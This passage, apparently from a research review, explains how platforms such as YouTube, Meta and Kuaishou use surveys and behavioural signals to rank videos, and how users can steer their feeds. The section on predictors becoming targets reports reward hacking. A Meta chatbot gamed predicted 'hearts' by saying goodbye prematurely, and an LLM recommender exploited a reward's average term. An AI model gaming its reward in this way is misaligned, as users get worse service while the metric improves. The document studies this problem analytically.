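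The researchers then trained models to predict who would return the next day, defined as watching more than a small minimum of recommended videos. The basic model already used each user's activity from that day and the past 28 days. AUC measures how well a model ranks returning users above the others.

| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
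|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Plus likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Plus worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Plus match your interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the return question brought a significant improvement, of five percentage points. That is a lot for one answer about one video, and the answer was especially informative about people the platform knew little about.

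But only one of the three questions asks people to forecast the outcome the model is meant to predict. Someone who opens the app every morning might truthfully answer "very likely" after a dull video. Including past activity in the model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people know about plans that their history doesn't show. The test also compares users with one another, while a ranking model has to compare videos for the same user. Asking the same people about several videos would show how much their answers depend on the video.

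The A/B test comes closer to what is needed for a ranking model. The researchers trained a model to predict the answers and used it to move videos up or down in the feed for 14 days.

| Outcome | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Communication between users | +0.052% | ±0.039 |
| How often users liked videos | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| How often users skipped videos | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
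| Prevalence of videos that users reported | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Signs of negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| Presses of "Not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825% | ±0.075 |

The paper also calls these changes percentage points, but they are probably percentages, because a number of sessions can't change by percentage points. The effect on return visits is about three extra sessions in every 10,000, and it only just exceeds the margin of error. The fall in complaints is much larger and more certain. The table lists only statistically significant changes, so it doesn't show which other measures stayed the same. The test also had no version based on "worth your time", so it doesn't show whether the return question is better for ranking or only for forecasting.

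### Whose goal does the question serve?

A company earns money when people come back. If it picks the survey question whose answers best predict whether they will, it may get better at predicting its own success and call the result the user's preference. Zou and colleagues point out that people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

Bakhshi and colleagues reply that users state their own intentions in the survey, which makes the ranking easier to interpret than one based on guesses from behaviour. They also stress that return visits, engagement and content quality all improved together, and conclude that this kind of optimisation can resolve the trade-off between growth and responsibility. The fall in "Not interested" complaints supports them to some extent, because the survey never asked about complaints. But moreish videos may not attract many complaints, so complaints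 could fall while regret stayed the same.

The two-selves model also gives some support for using return visits, because in it the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A return visit is therefore better evidence of value than a long session. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if sessions grow longer while fewer people choose to use the platform, its content is probably moreish. But a return visit shows only that the user expected the app to be at least as good as the alternative, not how much better, and it shows less when people open the app without deciding to.

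The results by topic are a reason not to rely on the return question alone. Bakhshi and colleagues take them as a sign that the question adapts to different kinds of value. But the question's link with time well spent was weaker for the group of topics that included celebrities, and Kleinberg and colleagues give celebrity gossip as their example of content likely to be moreish. Some people may expect to return for videos they consider a poor use of their time. Correlations can't show how common this is, but asking the same person both questions about the same video would.

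The length of the study is another limit. The 2025 preprint of *Retentive Relevance* presented the question as a way to capture long-term satisfaction, while the final version claims only to predict return over a short period. Two weeks may be too short even for that narrower claim. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows that results measured soon after a ranking change are biased indicators of long-term performance, because the change affects who joins and who leaves, and the mix of users takes time to settle. The ethics checklist in the final version of *Retentive Relevance* names the risk of increasing retention in ways that harm well-being, but the discussion doesn't address it.

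Beaupré describes YouTube's goal as getting people to return and to feel that the platform delivered. A survey could likewise ask both whether a video was worth the user's time and whether they would come back for more. The evening gossip viewer would answer no to the first question and yes to the second. But this would require two answers from the same person, which is difficult for a platform that already gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

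## How does a ranking model learn from so few answers?

With so few answers, a platform has almost no direct evidence of what a particular user thinks of a particular video. But it records behaviour for every view. If it can learn how opinions relate to behaviour, it can estimate the opinions that users didn't give. Researchers at Twitter, Meta and Kuaishou have each tried a different way of doing this.

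### Value as a hidden variable

Milli and colleagues treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and studied notifications in which Twitter recommended a tweet. They used the "See less often" button, rather than a survey, as their anchor, the one behaviour whose meaning they fixed in advance.

One button can help to estimate the value behind every other behaviour. As a made-up example, suppose Twitter's algorithm sends a million of these notifications and people click on 150,000 of them.

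1. The researchers assume that half of the million, or 500,000, are worthless.
2. Twitter also sends some notifications at random, and the researchers assume that all of these are worthless. If people click on 10% of them, they should also click on 10% of the worthless ones that the algorithm sent, which makes 50,000.
3. People press "See less often" on 1,000 of the notifications they clicked. By assumption, nobody presses it on a notification they value, so people press it on 1,000 of the 50,000 worthless ones they clicked, or 2%.
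4. People also reply to 2,000 of the tweets they clicked, and press "See less often" on three of those. Three presses at a rate of 2% imply about 150 worthless tweets, so the other 1,850, or 92.5%, had value.

Milli and colleagues make three assumptions about the anchor. First, value affects how likely people are to press the button, whatever else they have done. Second, pressing it does not influence the other behaviours, which is plausible because it is usually the last thing a user does with a tweet. Third, once someone has pressed it, the behaviours that led to the press reveal nothing more about value. They prove that with these assumptions and estimates like those in the first two steps, the data determine the probability of value for every combination of behaviours.

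Applied to three days of data from all users, the method estimated the probability of value at 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply. The model also learned from combinations of behaviours. A long session suggested value if the user had entered the app by opening the notification (91%), but not if they were already in the app when they clicked on it (64%). An ordinary weighted sum of behaviours can't represent that difference.

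The results depend heavily on which behaviours the researchers connect in the model. People often click on a tweet to find out what it is before they press "See less often". When the researchers left out this connection, a click lowered the probability of value from an initial 50% to 32%.

There is also some reason to doubt the 93% for replies. Step 4 works only if people who reply to a worthless tweet are as likely to press the button as people who just click on one. Someone who replies in anger may prefer to keep arguing, and the model would count the missing press as a sign of value. It would make the same mistake with people who can't stop watching something they later regret. Milli and colleagues considered using likes as the anchor, but people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. They suggest comparing the model's estimates with survey answers, but they tested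 only whether the estimates were plausible.

### A small layer that predicts answers

Meta trains a model directly on survey answers. Its main ranking model already predicts many responses to each video on Facebook Reels. The User True Interest Survey model, or UTIS, is a small layer that takes these predictions as inputs, along with some information about the user and the video. It outputs the probability that the user would say the video matches their interests. The main model has already learned from an enormous number of views, so the small layer only has to learn from the survey answers how to combine the main model's predictions.

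Meta compared UTIS with its older rules for guessing users' interests:

| Measure | Older rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

The 48.3% is the precision of Meta's older rules for identifying videos that match users' interests. It doesn't mean that users were interested in only 48.3% of what they saw, or that Meta's ranking was wrong half the time. The three measures together imply that about 39% of all the videos matched users' interests, and both columns give the same result. Picking videos at random would therefore have had a precision of about 39%, so the older rules were only a little better than chance. Calling every video a mismatch would have been right about 61% of the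 time, slightly more often than the rules were. The 39% depends on where Meta divided its five-point answer scale into "match" and "no match".

In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. The ratings are good evidence because they are new answers from people who used the new system, although UTIS was trained to predict answers to the same question. Meta also uses UTIS to help choose candidates at the retrieval stage.

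In the final ranking, the prediction becomes another term in the value formula. In the earlier example with three videos, the order was A, B, C when a like was worth five clicks. The new score adds 0.5 · P(satisfied), where P(satisfied) is the predicted probability of a positive answer.

| Video | Score from clicks and likes | P(satisfied) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
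| B | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.68 |

The order reverses, as it would with any weight above 0.25, while a weight below 0.1 would change nothing. As with likes, someone has to choose the weight.

Real predictions would probably differ less. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, one platform's predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with actual answers. If half of all answers are positive, well-calibrated predictions this weak would mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.6. With predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the three videos, C would still come first with 0.63, but A and B would tie at 0.60.

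A weak predictor can still improve a feed, because random errors tend to cancel out over many views. Systematic errors don't, and in the same review, several platforms reported that a single model performed differently on topics such as cats and politics. Platforms may need to collect extra answers on topics where the model does badly.

### Separate parameters for survey answers

If a platform trains one large model on both behaviour and survey answers, the behaviour can easily outweigh the answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes Kuaishou's EASQ, which uses separate parameters for the answers.

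EASQ adds a small correction to the main model's internal representation of each user and video. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which builds a large grid of numbers by multiplying two thin ones. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 grid has a million adjustable numbers, but one built from a 1,000 by 8 grid and an 8 by 1,000 grid has only 16,000. A few answers can train 16,000 numbers more reliably than a million.

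Two branches then use the corrected representation. The main branch predicts which videos will do well by behaviour, and the satisfaction branch predicts which ones users will call satisfying. Each branch can read the whole representation, but behavioural data can't change the correction, and the satisfaction branch's training can't change the rest. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

total loss = L(main) + λ₁ · L(satisfaction) + λ₂ · L(DPO)

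The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the survey answers count. The first term compares pairs of videos in which users' behaviour favoured video i over video j:

L(main) = −log σ(yᵢ − yⱼ)

Here y is the main branch's score, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the model scores the favoured video further above the other. The second term has the same form but uses the satisfaction branch's scores, s, and pairs of videos with different survey answers.

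The third term carries those answers over to the main branch. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs:

L(DPO) = −log σ( β · [ log(y₊/s₊) − log(y₋/s₋) ] )

The plus sign marks the satisfying video, the minus sign marks the unsatisfying one, and β is 0.1. Ordinary DPO keeps the model from changing too much by comparing it with a frozen earlier copy. EASQ instead compares the model with the satisfaction branch, which keeps learning from new answers. This term changes only the main model.

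Suppose the main branch gives the satisfying video 0.4 and the unsatisfying one 0.5, while the satisfaction branch gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The loss is 0.740. It falls to 0.717 if the main branch swaps its two scores, and to 0.693 if it matches the satisfaction branch's ratio of two to one. It keeps falling if the main branch favors the satisfying video by more than that. The loss term therefore pushes the main branch toward users' answers, and pushes slightly harder when the satisfaction branch separates the videos more clearly. With β at 0.1 and scores like these, that difference is small, so the answers affect training much more than the satisfaction branch's scores do.

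When someone opens the app, only the main branch's score determines the ranking. Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days on 5.1% of its main traffic, in two parts of its service:

| Outcome | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention | +0.04% | +0.04% |

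The gains in satisfaction are small, but engagement also rose, whereas the tolerance experiment by Zou and colleagues mostly reduced time on the platform.

Raising λ₂, the weight on questionnaire answers, improved the rankings at first and then made them worse, even though the engineers judged the rankings by questionnaire answers. They attribute the decline to the model learning less from behaviour when the few answers get too much weight. A company therefore can't assume that giving satisfaction more weight will make users more satisfied.

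Meta's design is easier to inspect because P(satisfied) is a separate term. Engineers can see how much it adds to a video's score and switch it off. EASQ blends the survey answers into the main score, so engineers can't see how much they contribute, but the main model can respond to new answers as they arrive.

### Repairing watch time

Survey answers would matter less if behaviour were better evidence of what users want. Watch time is an obvious measure to correct, because it depends so much on a video's length. Someone who watches forty seconds of a five-minute video may be less interested than someone who watches all of a twenty-second clip. Using the percentage watched instead favours short videos, because they are easier to finish.

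At ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, compared each viewing time with two sets of others. One came from everybody who watched the same video, and the other from the same user's views of videos of similar length. Suppose someone watches a video for longer than 80% of its viewers did, and for longer than 60% of their own comparable views. The method converts these percentages into positions on a bell curve, z, and combines them:

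combined z = (z from video + z from user)/√2 = (0.84 + 0.25)/1.41 = 0.77

This corresponds to the 78th percentile. In an online test, ranking by the combined measure raised watch time by 0.32% and reduced skips by 0.86%.

Comparing the viewing times of people who watched the same video removes the effect of anything that influences them all equally. That includes the video's length, as intended, but also its quality, since every video's viewing times average out at the 50th percentile, whether it is excellent or dull. If a video is hard for everyone to stop watching, the comparison removes much of that effect too. Comparing one user's viewing times across different videos keeps both effects. Neither comparison can separate quality from the difficulty of stopping, and Liu and colleagues measured success only by behaviour.

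A second problem is that behavioural signals conflict. A video may come first by predicted watch time and last by predicted likes. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Kuaishou model to output an uncertainty with each score, with higher values when the signals conflict. Training then gives more weight to pairs of videos with high uncertainty, because pairs that every signal ranks the same way are easy to learn and would otherwise dominate training. The method needs no survey answers, so Kuaishou could use its questionnaires as a more independent check. Shao and colleagues report that the new rankings fitted the questionnaire answers better.

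*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, September 2026) returns to the idea of hidden value in a study of YouTube Shorts. Its model predicts each response in two parts. A baseline uses only the video's length, the user's general habits and the context of the session. The rest of the model condenses all its information about the user and the video into three hidden numbers, which represent consumption, active response and whether the reaction is positive or negative. The baseline trains separately, and the hidden numbers account only for what it can't explain. If someone likes nearly every video, for instance, another like gives little information about this one.

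Milli and colleagues used one button to define value. Chang and colleagues instead use three hidden numbers and restrict which responses each can affect. Viewing depends on consumption, while likes, dislikes and survey-style answers depend on the other two. The ranking score leaves out one of those two, active response, because a strong reaction isn't evidence of preference unless its direction is known. This could reduce the reward for angry replies, provided that dislikes or other signals reveal the anger.

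The new model predicted likes and dislikes better than YouTube's existing one. It was worse overall at predicting whether people would finish a video, but better for videos longer than a minute. In a 14-day A/B test, it raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The paper doesn't define this measure, so it is hard to know how closely it matches what viewers would say themselves. The model can remove the effect of video length from watch time without learning whether a viewer wished they had stopped watching.

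### When the predictor becomes the target

Predicted satisfaction is still a proxy, and a predictor that is accurate on average can fail once a system ranks by it. Engineers usually test a predictor on videos that the old system showed. The new system favours the videos with the highest predictions, and some of those predictions are high because they are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation can concentrate on cases where the error is large and positive. If a predictor badly overrates 1% of 1,500 candidate videos, those 15 videos may be enough to fill the top of the feed.

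*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs of a language model:

| Output | Frequency before optimisation | True acceptability | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The predictor ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it would do well in most tests. But a system that always chooses the highest-scoring output would choose the third one every time, and average acceptability would fall from 0.74 to 0.4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this happening in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, where optimizing harder for the scores of learned models of human preference eventually made the results worse by a more reliable standard.

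In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from a Meta chatbot would get a heart, a reaction that real users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts. The researchers then trained new versions partly to write replies that the model predicted were likely to get a heart.

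| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too soon, sometimes several times in a row. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

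The predictor was right that the new versions would get more hearts, but hearts were no longer a reliable sign of a good conversation. A satisfaction predictor can therefore fail because its predictions drift away from users' answers or because those answers stop reflecting what the platform wanted to know.

Optimisation can also make recommendations less varied without much change in accuracy. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained a language model to recommend Amazon beauty products, using a preference score that a conventional recommender had learned from users' histories. The number of products the model ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. The share of users whose next product appeared in the top ten barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%.

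This came largely from the part of the score that is the same for every user. A product with a high average score earns a good reward from most recommendations, so the model learned to recommend it widely. A model trained on the averages alone ranked only 32 products first. When Li and colleagues subtracted each product's average from its score, the number rose to 1,830, though accuracy fell slightly to 8.1%. This correction would be riskier for a satisfaction predictor, because a video with a high average satisfaction score may simply be good.

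Some engineers try to avoid these problems by training on real reactions instead of predicted ones. Kuaishou's *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) warns that a recommender can exploit errors in a learned reward model, and says that users' feedback directly reflects their real preferences. But the feedback in its test came mainly from how long people played each video, so this approach removes the predictor's errors but keeps the flaws of watch time. In Kuaishou's main app, both rewards raised time in the app by about 0.3%, but the learned reward raised comments by 15.5% and the feedback raised them by 0.9%.

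### How fresh surveys can reveal the problem

A platform can catch the first kind of failure by continuing to survey random views after it changes the ranking and holding some of the answers out of training. Suppose the model predicts that users will be satisfied with 75% of the videos they now see, but only 68% of the held-out answers are positive. With 500 answers, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. At Kuaishou's response rate, collecting 500 answers would take more than five million views. A platform with a billion views a day would get that many from 1% of its traffic in about half a day.

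The platform could repeat this test with several weights on P(satisfied), much as Han and colleagues did with hearts. Predicted satisfaction should rise with the weight. Once actual satisfaction stops rising with it, further increases only exploit the predictor's mistakes. Users' actual answers improved in the A/B tests at Meta and Kuaishou, which suggests that neither company had reached that point.

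Random surveys are also harder to manipulate than likes or reports, since people can't choose which videos they rate. But creators can still learn what gets a good answer. A cheerful ending might make more people press "Satisfied" without making the video any better, and new answers to the same question would then improve along with the predictions. New surveys would also miss the same people who never answered before.

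To find the second kind of failure, a platform has to ask a different question, preferably at a different time, and never train the model on the answers. For example, a platform that optimises for satisfaction during a video could ask a random group of users the next day whether their time on the app was well spent. If satisfaction rises while these answers get worse, the platform has started to optimise the survey instead of the experience. The drawback is that reserving answers for this check leaves fewer for training.

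## Can users state their preferences directly, or send an agent to act on them?

Survey answers influence a feed only indirectly, through a model that predicts them. Users who know what they want could instead tell the system directly, and since late 2025 Meta has been adding ways to do this on Instagram, Threads and Facebook.

### What people can write

Facebook's older controls were buttons on posts, added in 2022 as "Show more" and "Show less" and later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Pressing "Not interested" doesn't specify why. A user who presses it on a clip of a football manager shouting at a referee might be tired of football, of that manager or of shouting.

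Language models make more precise requests possible. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, explained how in a June 2026 post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. People can't read the embeddings that ranking systems use, but a language model can label a cluster of items with similar embeddings, for example as "men's fashion". Instagram can then show users the topics it infers they like, and users can correct the list in words.

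By October 2026 Meta offered these controls:

| Control | What the user can do | How long it lasts or where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | See the inferred topics, add some and remove others | Reels, Explore and the main feed |
| Threads, "Dear Algo" | Ask for more or less of something in a public post | Three days |
| Threads, "Your Algo" | Make the same kind of request privately | One, three or seven days |
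| Facebook, "Your Algorithm" | Add or remove topics, or describe interests to a chatbot | Main feed and Reels |

Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* reports that Instagram began testing its version, Your Algorithm, on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to Explore in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Dear Algo came to Threads, Meta's rival to X, in February 2026. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests using it to see more posts during a live basketball game, or fewer about a TV show you haven't caught up on. People can also repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed. A private version of Dear Algo came later, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*.

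Facebook's plain-language control is the newest. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the feed responds immediately. Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", which deals with the problem that a button press alone doesn't explain what the person liked or disliked.

Instagram users still could not request more posts from accounts they follow, according to *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026). This is odd, because following an account is the clearest request most people ever make. Mosseri wrote that Instagram was working on letting users request particular people, moods and types of content.

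### Does the system obey a request or weigh it?

Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals (Trattner, 2026, *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*). It has published little about how. When Dear Algo launched, Meta did not disclose how much weight a request gets, how it handles conflicting requests, or what happens after a request's three days end, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

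To see why the weight matters, suppose a feed scores a gossip video at 0.50 and a cooking video at 0.40. The user asks for less gossip, and the system subtracts 0.15 from every gossip video.

| | Gossip video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| After the request | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| After the user watches several gossip clips | 0.45 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the clips have raised gossip's predicted engagement to 0.60, so gossip comes first again even after the subtraction, even though the user never withdrew the request. If the system had treated the request as a rule and excluded gossip, the clips would have made no difference.

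Sometimes the user really has changed their mind, and a system that ignored this would also be annoying. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives an example where the user hasn't. A friend is waiting for test results for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read everything about it. The results are good and you move on, but your feed keeps showing you content about the illness. Resetting the whole profile is a crude remedy. Instagram's reset, for example, also discards useful interests and then starts learning from behaviour again.

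Trattner wants platforms to distinguish a soft "show less", which can adapt to later behaviour, from a pause or removal, which should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it. A request also needs a scope. Someone may want to keep their local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos, so the control has to separate the source from the subject and style of coverage. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject completely.

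The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't use profiling. Neither rule specifies how long a correction has to last. Guidelines from 2025 on protecting minors do recommend feedback with lasting effects, but they are voluntary.

### Testing the buttons

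In the best-known test of older controls, from 2022, the Mozilla Foundation recruited 22,722 YouTube users who installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos. Depending on the user's group, the button sent one of YouTube's own types of feedback or, for comparison, sent nothing. The researchers then counted how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
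|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

"Don't recommend this channel" worked best and has the clearest meaning, since a channel has exact limits and "not interested" could refer to almost anything. The measurement may partly explain the weak results, because a model decided which videos were similar, and a user who rejects one video hasn't necessarily rejected everything like it. Even so, 43% is low for such a plain instruction.

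Plain-language controls should better capture what users mean, but the platform may still give them too little weight. Trattner proposes testing them over time. An audit would check whether an excluded topic returns early, and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline is needed because a topic can become rarer for everyone, as football does after a World Cup. Comparing these users with similar users who made no request would show how much of the drop the control caused.

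Asking users whether they like a control would be a poor way to test whether it changes what they see. In the experiment by Alqabandi and colleagues, merely having a filter made people more satisfied with a platform, even though the posts were the same. Users may also ignore the control. Social Media Today wrote of Instagram's, "People won't use it, of course", and a company can advertise a control that hardly anyone opens while leaving the default feed unchanged.

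### Building a whole feed from instructions

Some research systems let the user's instructions determine the ranking. Bonsai, which researchers at Princeton University presented in 2025, asks people to describe the feed they want. It turns the description into a plan, then finds, filters and ranks posts, and the user can inspect and change each step. Fifteen users of the social network Bluesky tried it over several days. They found new content and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. The study shows that the method is workable, but it was too small to show whether many people would make that effort.

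Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ask for values instead of topics. They use the same list of 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues did in their study of X. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each value, and the user decides which values to promote or reduce. In simplified notation,

score = w₁ · (caring) + w₂ · (achievement) + w₃ · (tradition) + …

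This has the same form as a platform's value formula, but the user sets the weights, and the terms describe the post instead of predicting a reaction to it. The researchers chose this list because it describes which values conflict. For example, caring for others conflicts with personal achievement, so promoting one works against the other.

One reason to let users set the weights is that people want different things from the same post. Some would rather never see misinformation, while others want to know what their relatives are reading so they can discuss it with them. A single setting wouldn't suit both groups.

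Two experiments used people's own X feeds, one with 141 participants and one with 250. In the smaller experiment, a questionnaire about participants' values set the weights. In the larger one, participants moved the controls themselves and watched the feed change. Both groups then saw a feed ranked by values next to the normal engagement feed, without labels, and had to say which was which.

Participants could tell the two apart. This became harder when they had adjusted several values at once, but the difficulty levelled off as the number of values grew. One would expect this from a weighted sum. If someone promotes only caring, the top posts all express it, but if they promote six values, each top post may express a different mixture, so no single theme stands out.

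Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the value ranking and the engagement ranking was 0.06. Kendall's τ compares every pair of posts, so this means the two rankings put about 53% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

So the controls change the feed a great deal, and people can see what they asked for in the result. Neither finding shows that the new feed is better. A randomly shuffled feed would also have a τ near zero, and people can recognise a feed that matches their values without wanting to read it every morning. One advantage of direct controls over value questionnaires is that a participant who saw the feed fill with posts about tradition, and didn't enjoy them, could turn the control down again.

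### Training the algorithm by behaving differently

People without such controls often try to steer a feed through what they click and skip. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this can succeed. The model builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' idea that a user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to start a recommended item, and the impulsive self determines how long the person stays.

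In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while they work but also likes a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Once they press play, the service keeps playing similar songs until they stop it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a run of calm music is worth 10 to them and lasts 4 songs, while a run of the singer's music is worth 8 and lasts 10 songs. An algorithm that maximises listening recommends the singer. It will switch to calm music only if the listener accepts the singer's music less than 40% of the time, because it would then average fewer than the 4 songs that calm music gets.

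Refusing has a price. The listener gives up 8 now to get 10 instead of 8 on every later occasion. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much they care about later occasions. In the model, each future run counts γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1, which gives the listener an effective planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) runs. Refusing pays only if

1/(1 − γ) > r(calm) / [r(calm) − r(singer)]

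where r is the value of a run. Here the threshold is 10/(10 − 8), or 5 runs. A listener who plans further ahead than that refuses once and gets calm music from then on, so their loss is limited to that refusal. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time and keeps losing 2 per run. In Shirali's terms, the algorithm has aligned the user with its own objective.

Now suppose the service adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it costs the listener a little effort, worth 0.2. They can press it and still accept the singer just under 40% of the time, so they lose less while they get their message across. The threshold becomes

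[r(calm) − (0.4 · r(singer) − 0.2)] / [r(calm) − r(singer)] = (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5

The table shows the total value of each strategy as the listener sees it at the start.

| Planning horizon | Always accept | Refuse the singer | Press the button and accept sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 runs (γ = 0.75) | 32 | 30 | 33 |
| 10 runs (γ = 0.9) | 80 | 90 | 93 |

Someone with a horizon of four runs would have given in without the button, and with it they succeed.

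Under the formula, the threshold is highest when the tempting option is almost as good as the better one. The hardest cases to correct are therefore those with the least at stake each time, although small losses add up over thousands of sessions. The button also helps least where temptation is strongest. If the singer's runs lasted 40 songs instead of 10, the listener could accept only a tenth of them, and the threshold would fall from 5 to just 4.7.

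The button doesn't work by itself, either. The algorithm in the model optimizes only for listening time, so it uses a press only to predict what the listener will do next. If listeners press the button but still play every song by the singer, changing the recommendations wouldn't increase listening time. The same would apply to a sentence typed into Facebook's chatbot if the platform used it only to predict engagement better. To help people who can't resist what they have asked to avoid, the platform has to give weight to the request itself, apart from what it predicts about engagement.

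Shirali's threshold applies when the algorithm shows tempting content by default because of how the rest of the audience behaves. If enough other people want calm music and refuse the singer, the algorithm starts with calm music and nobody has to sacrifice anything. The model also assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, that their aim stays fixed during a session, and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. This last assumption makes one refusal very informative, because in the model people who prefer the singer never refuse. Real people sometimes skip songs they love, for example because the phone rings, so an actual service would probably need many refusals, and users would have to sacrifice more than the formula predicts.

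### Acting together

An algorithm also learns about each user from other users, so people can try to change one another's feeds. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 people and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with something, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. Some do this to support creators they believe the algorithm suppresses.

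Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that can't learn everyone's tastes in full, so it keeps the strongest patterns in its data and drops the rest. If a small group likes niche books that nobody else reads, the recommender drops that pattern and shows them bestsellers. Members of the majority can help by engaging with a niche book more than they want to. They have to engage enough that the recommender keeps the pattern, but not so much that it treats them as niche readers and their own recommendations get worse.

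The researchers tested this with reading histories from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books published in 2015, then trained three more versions on histories in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books each added one of ten niche books, along with one, three or seven older books by the niche authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed.

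Getting 80% of mainstream readers to take part would be very hard to organise, so the result shows what is possible more than what campaigns achieve. Fedorova and colleagues also find that a platform paid for engagement can gain from such a protest, because it creates more activity. Their model could equally describe bots or organised bad reviews, which use the same mechanism for worse ends. On Threads, reposting another user's Dear Algo request is a milder form of collective action, because each person changes only their own feed.

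### The case for a user's own agent

Controls and tactics leave the platform in charge of the ranking. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, argue that people should instead have an agent that they own and that deals with platforms for them. They give three reasons:

- **Context.** Each platform sees only what happens in its own app. An agent on the user's phone can also take account of their calendar, location and budget without sending this information to anyone.
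- **Reach.** Rebooking a missed flight or getting a refund may involve several companies, and no platform's recommender can act outside its own service.
- **Incentives.** A platform that earns money from advertising may offer more videos to someone who would be better off studying. Better technology makes it more effective at this, so the conflict won't disappear as models improve.

The third reason is the most important for alignment, but it only partly fits what Kleinberg and colleagues found. An agent without a commercial motive still harms its user if it misinterprets their behaviour. Its advantage is that it can ask them what they want. Some of the paper's researchers work for Huawei, which sells the phones such an agent would run on, so the paper does not come from an entirely neutral party.

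### Which tasks can people hand over?

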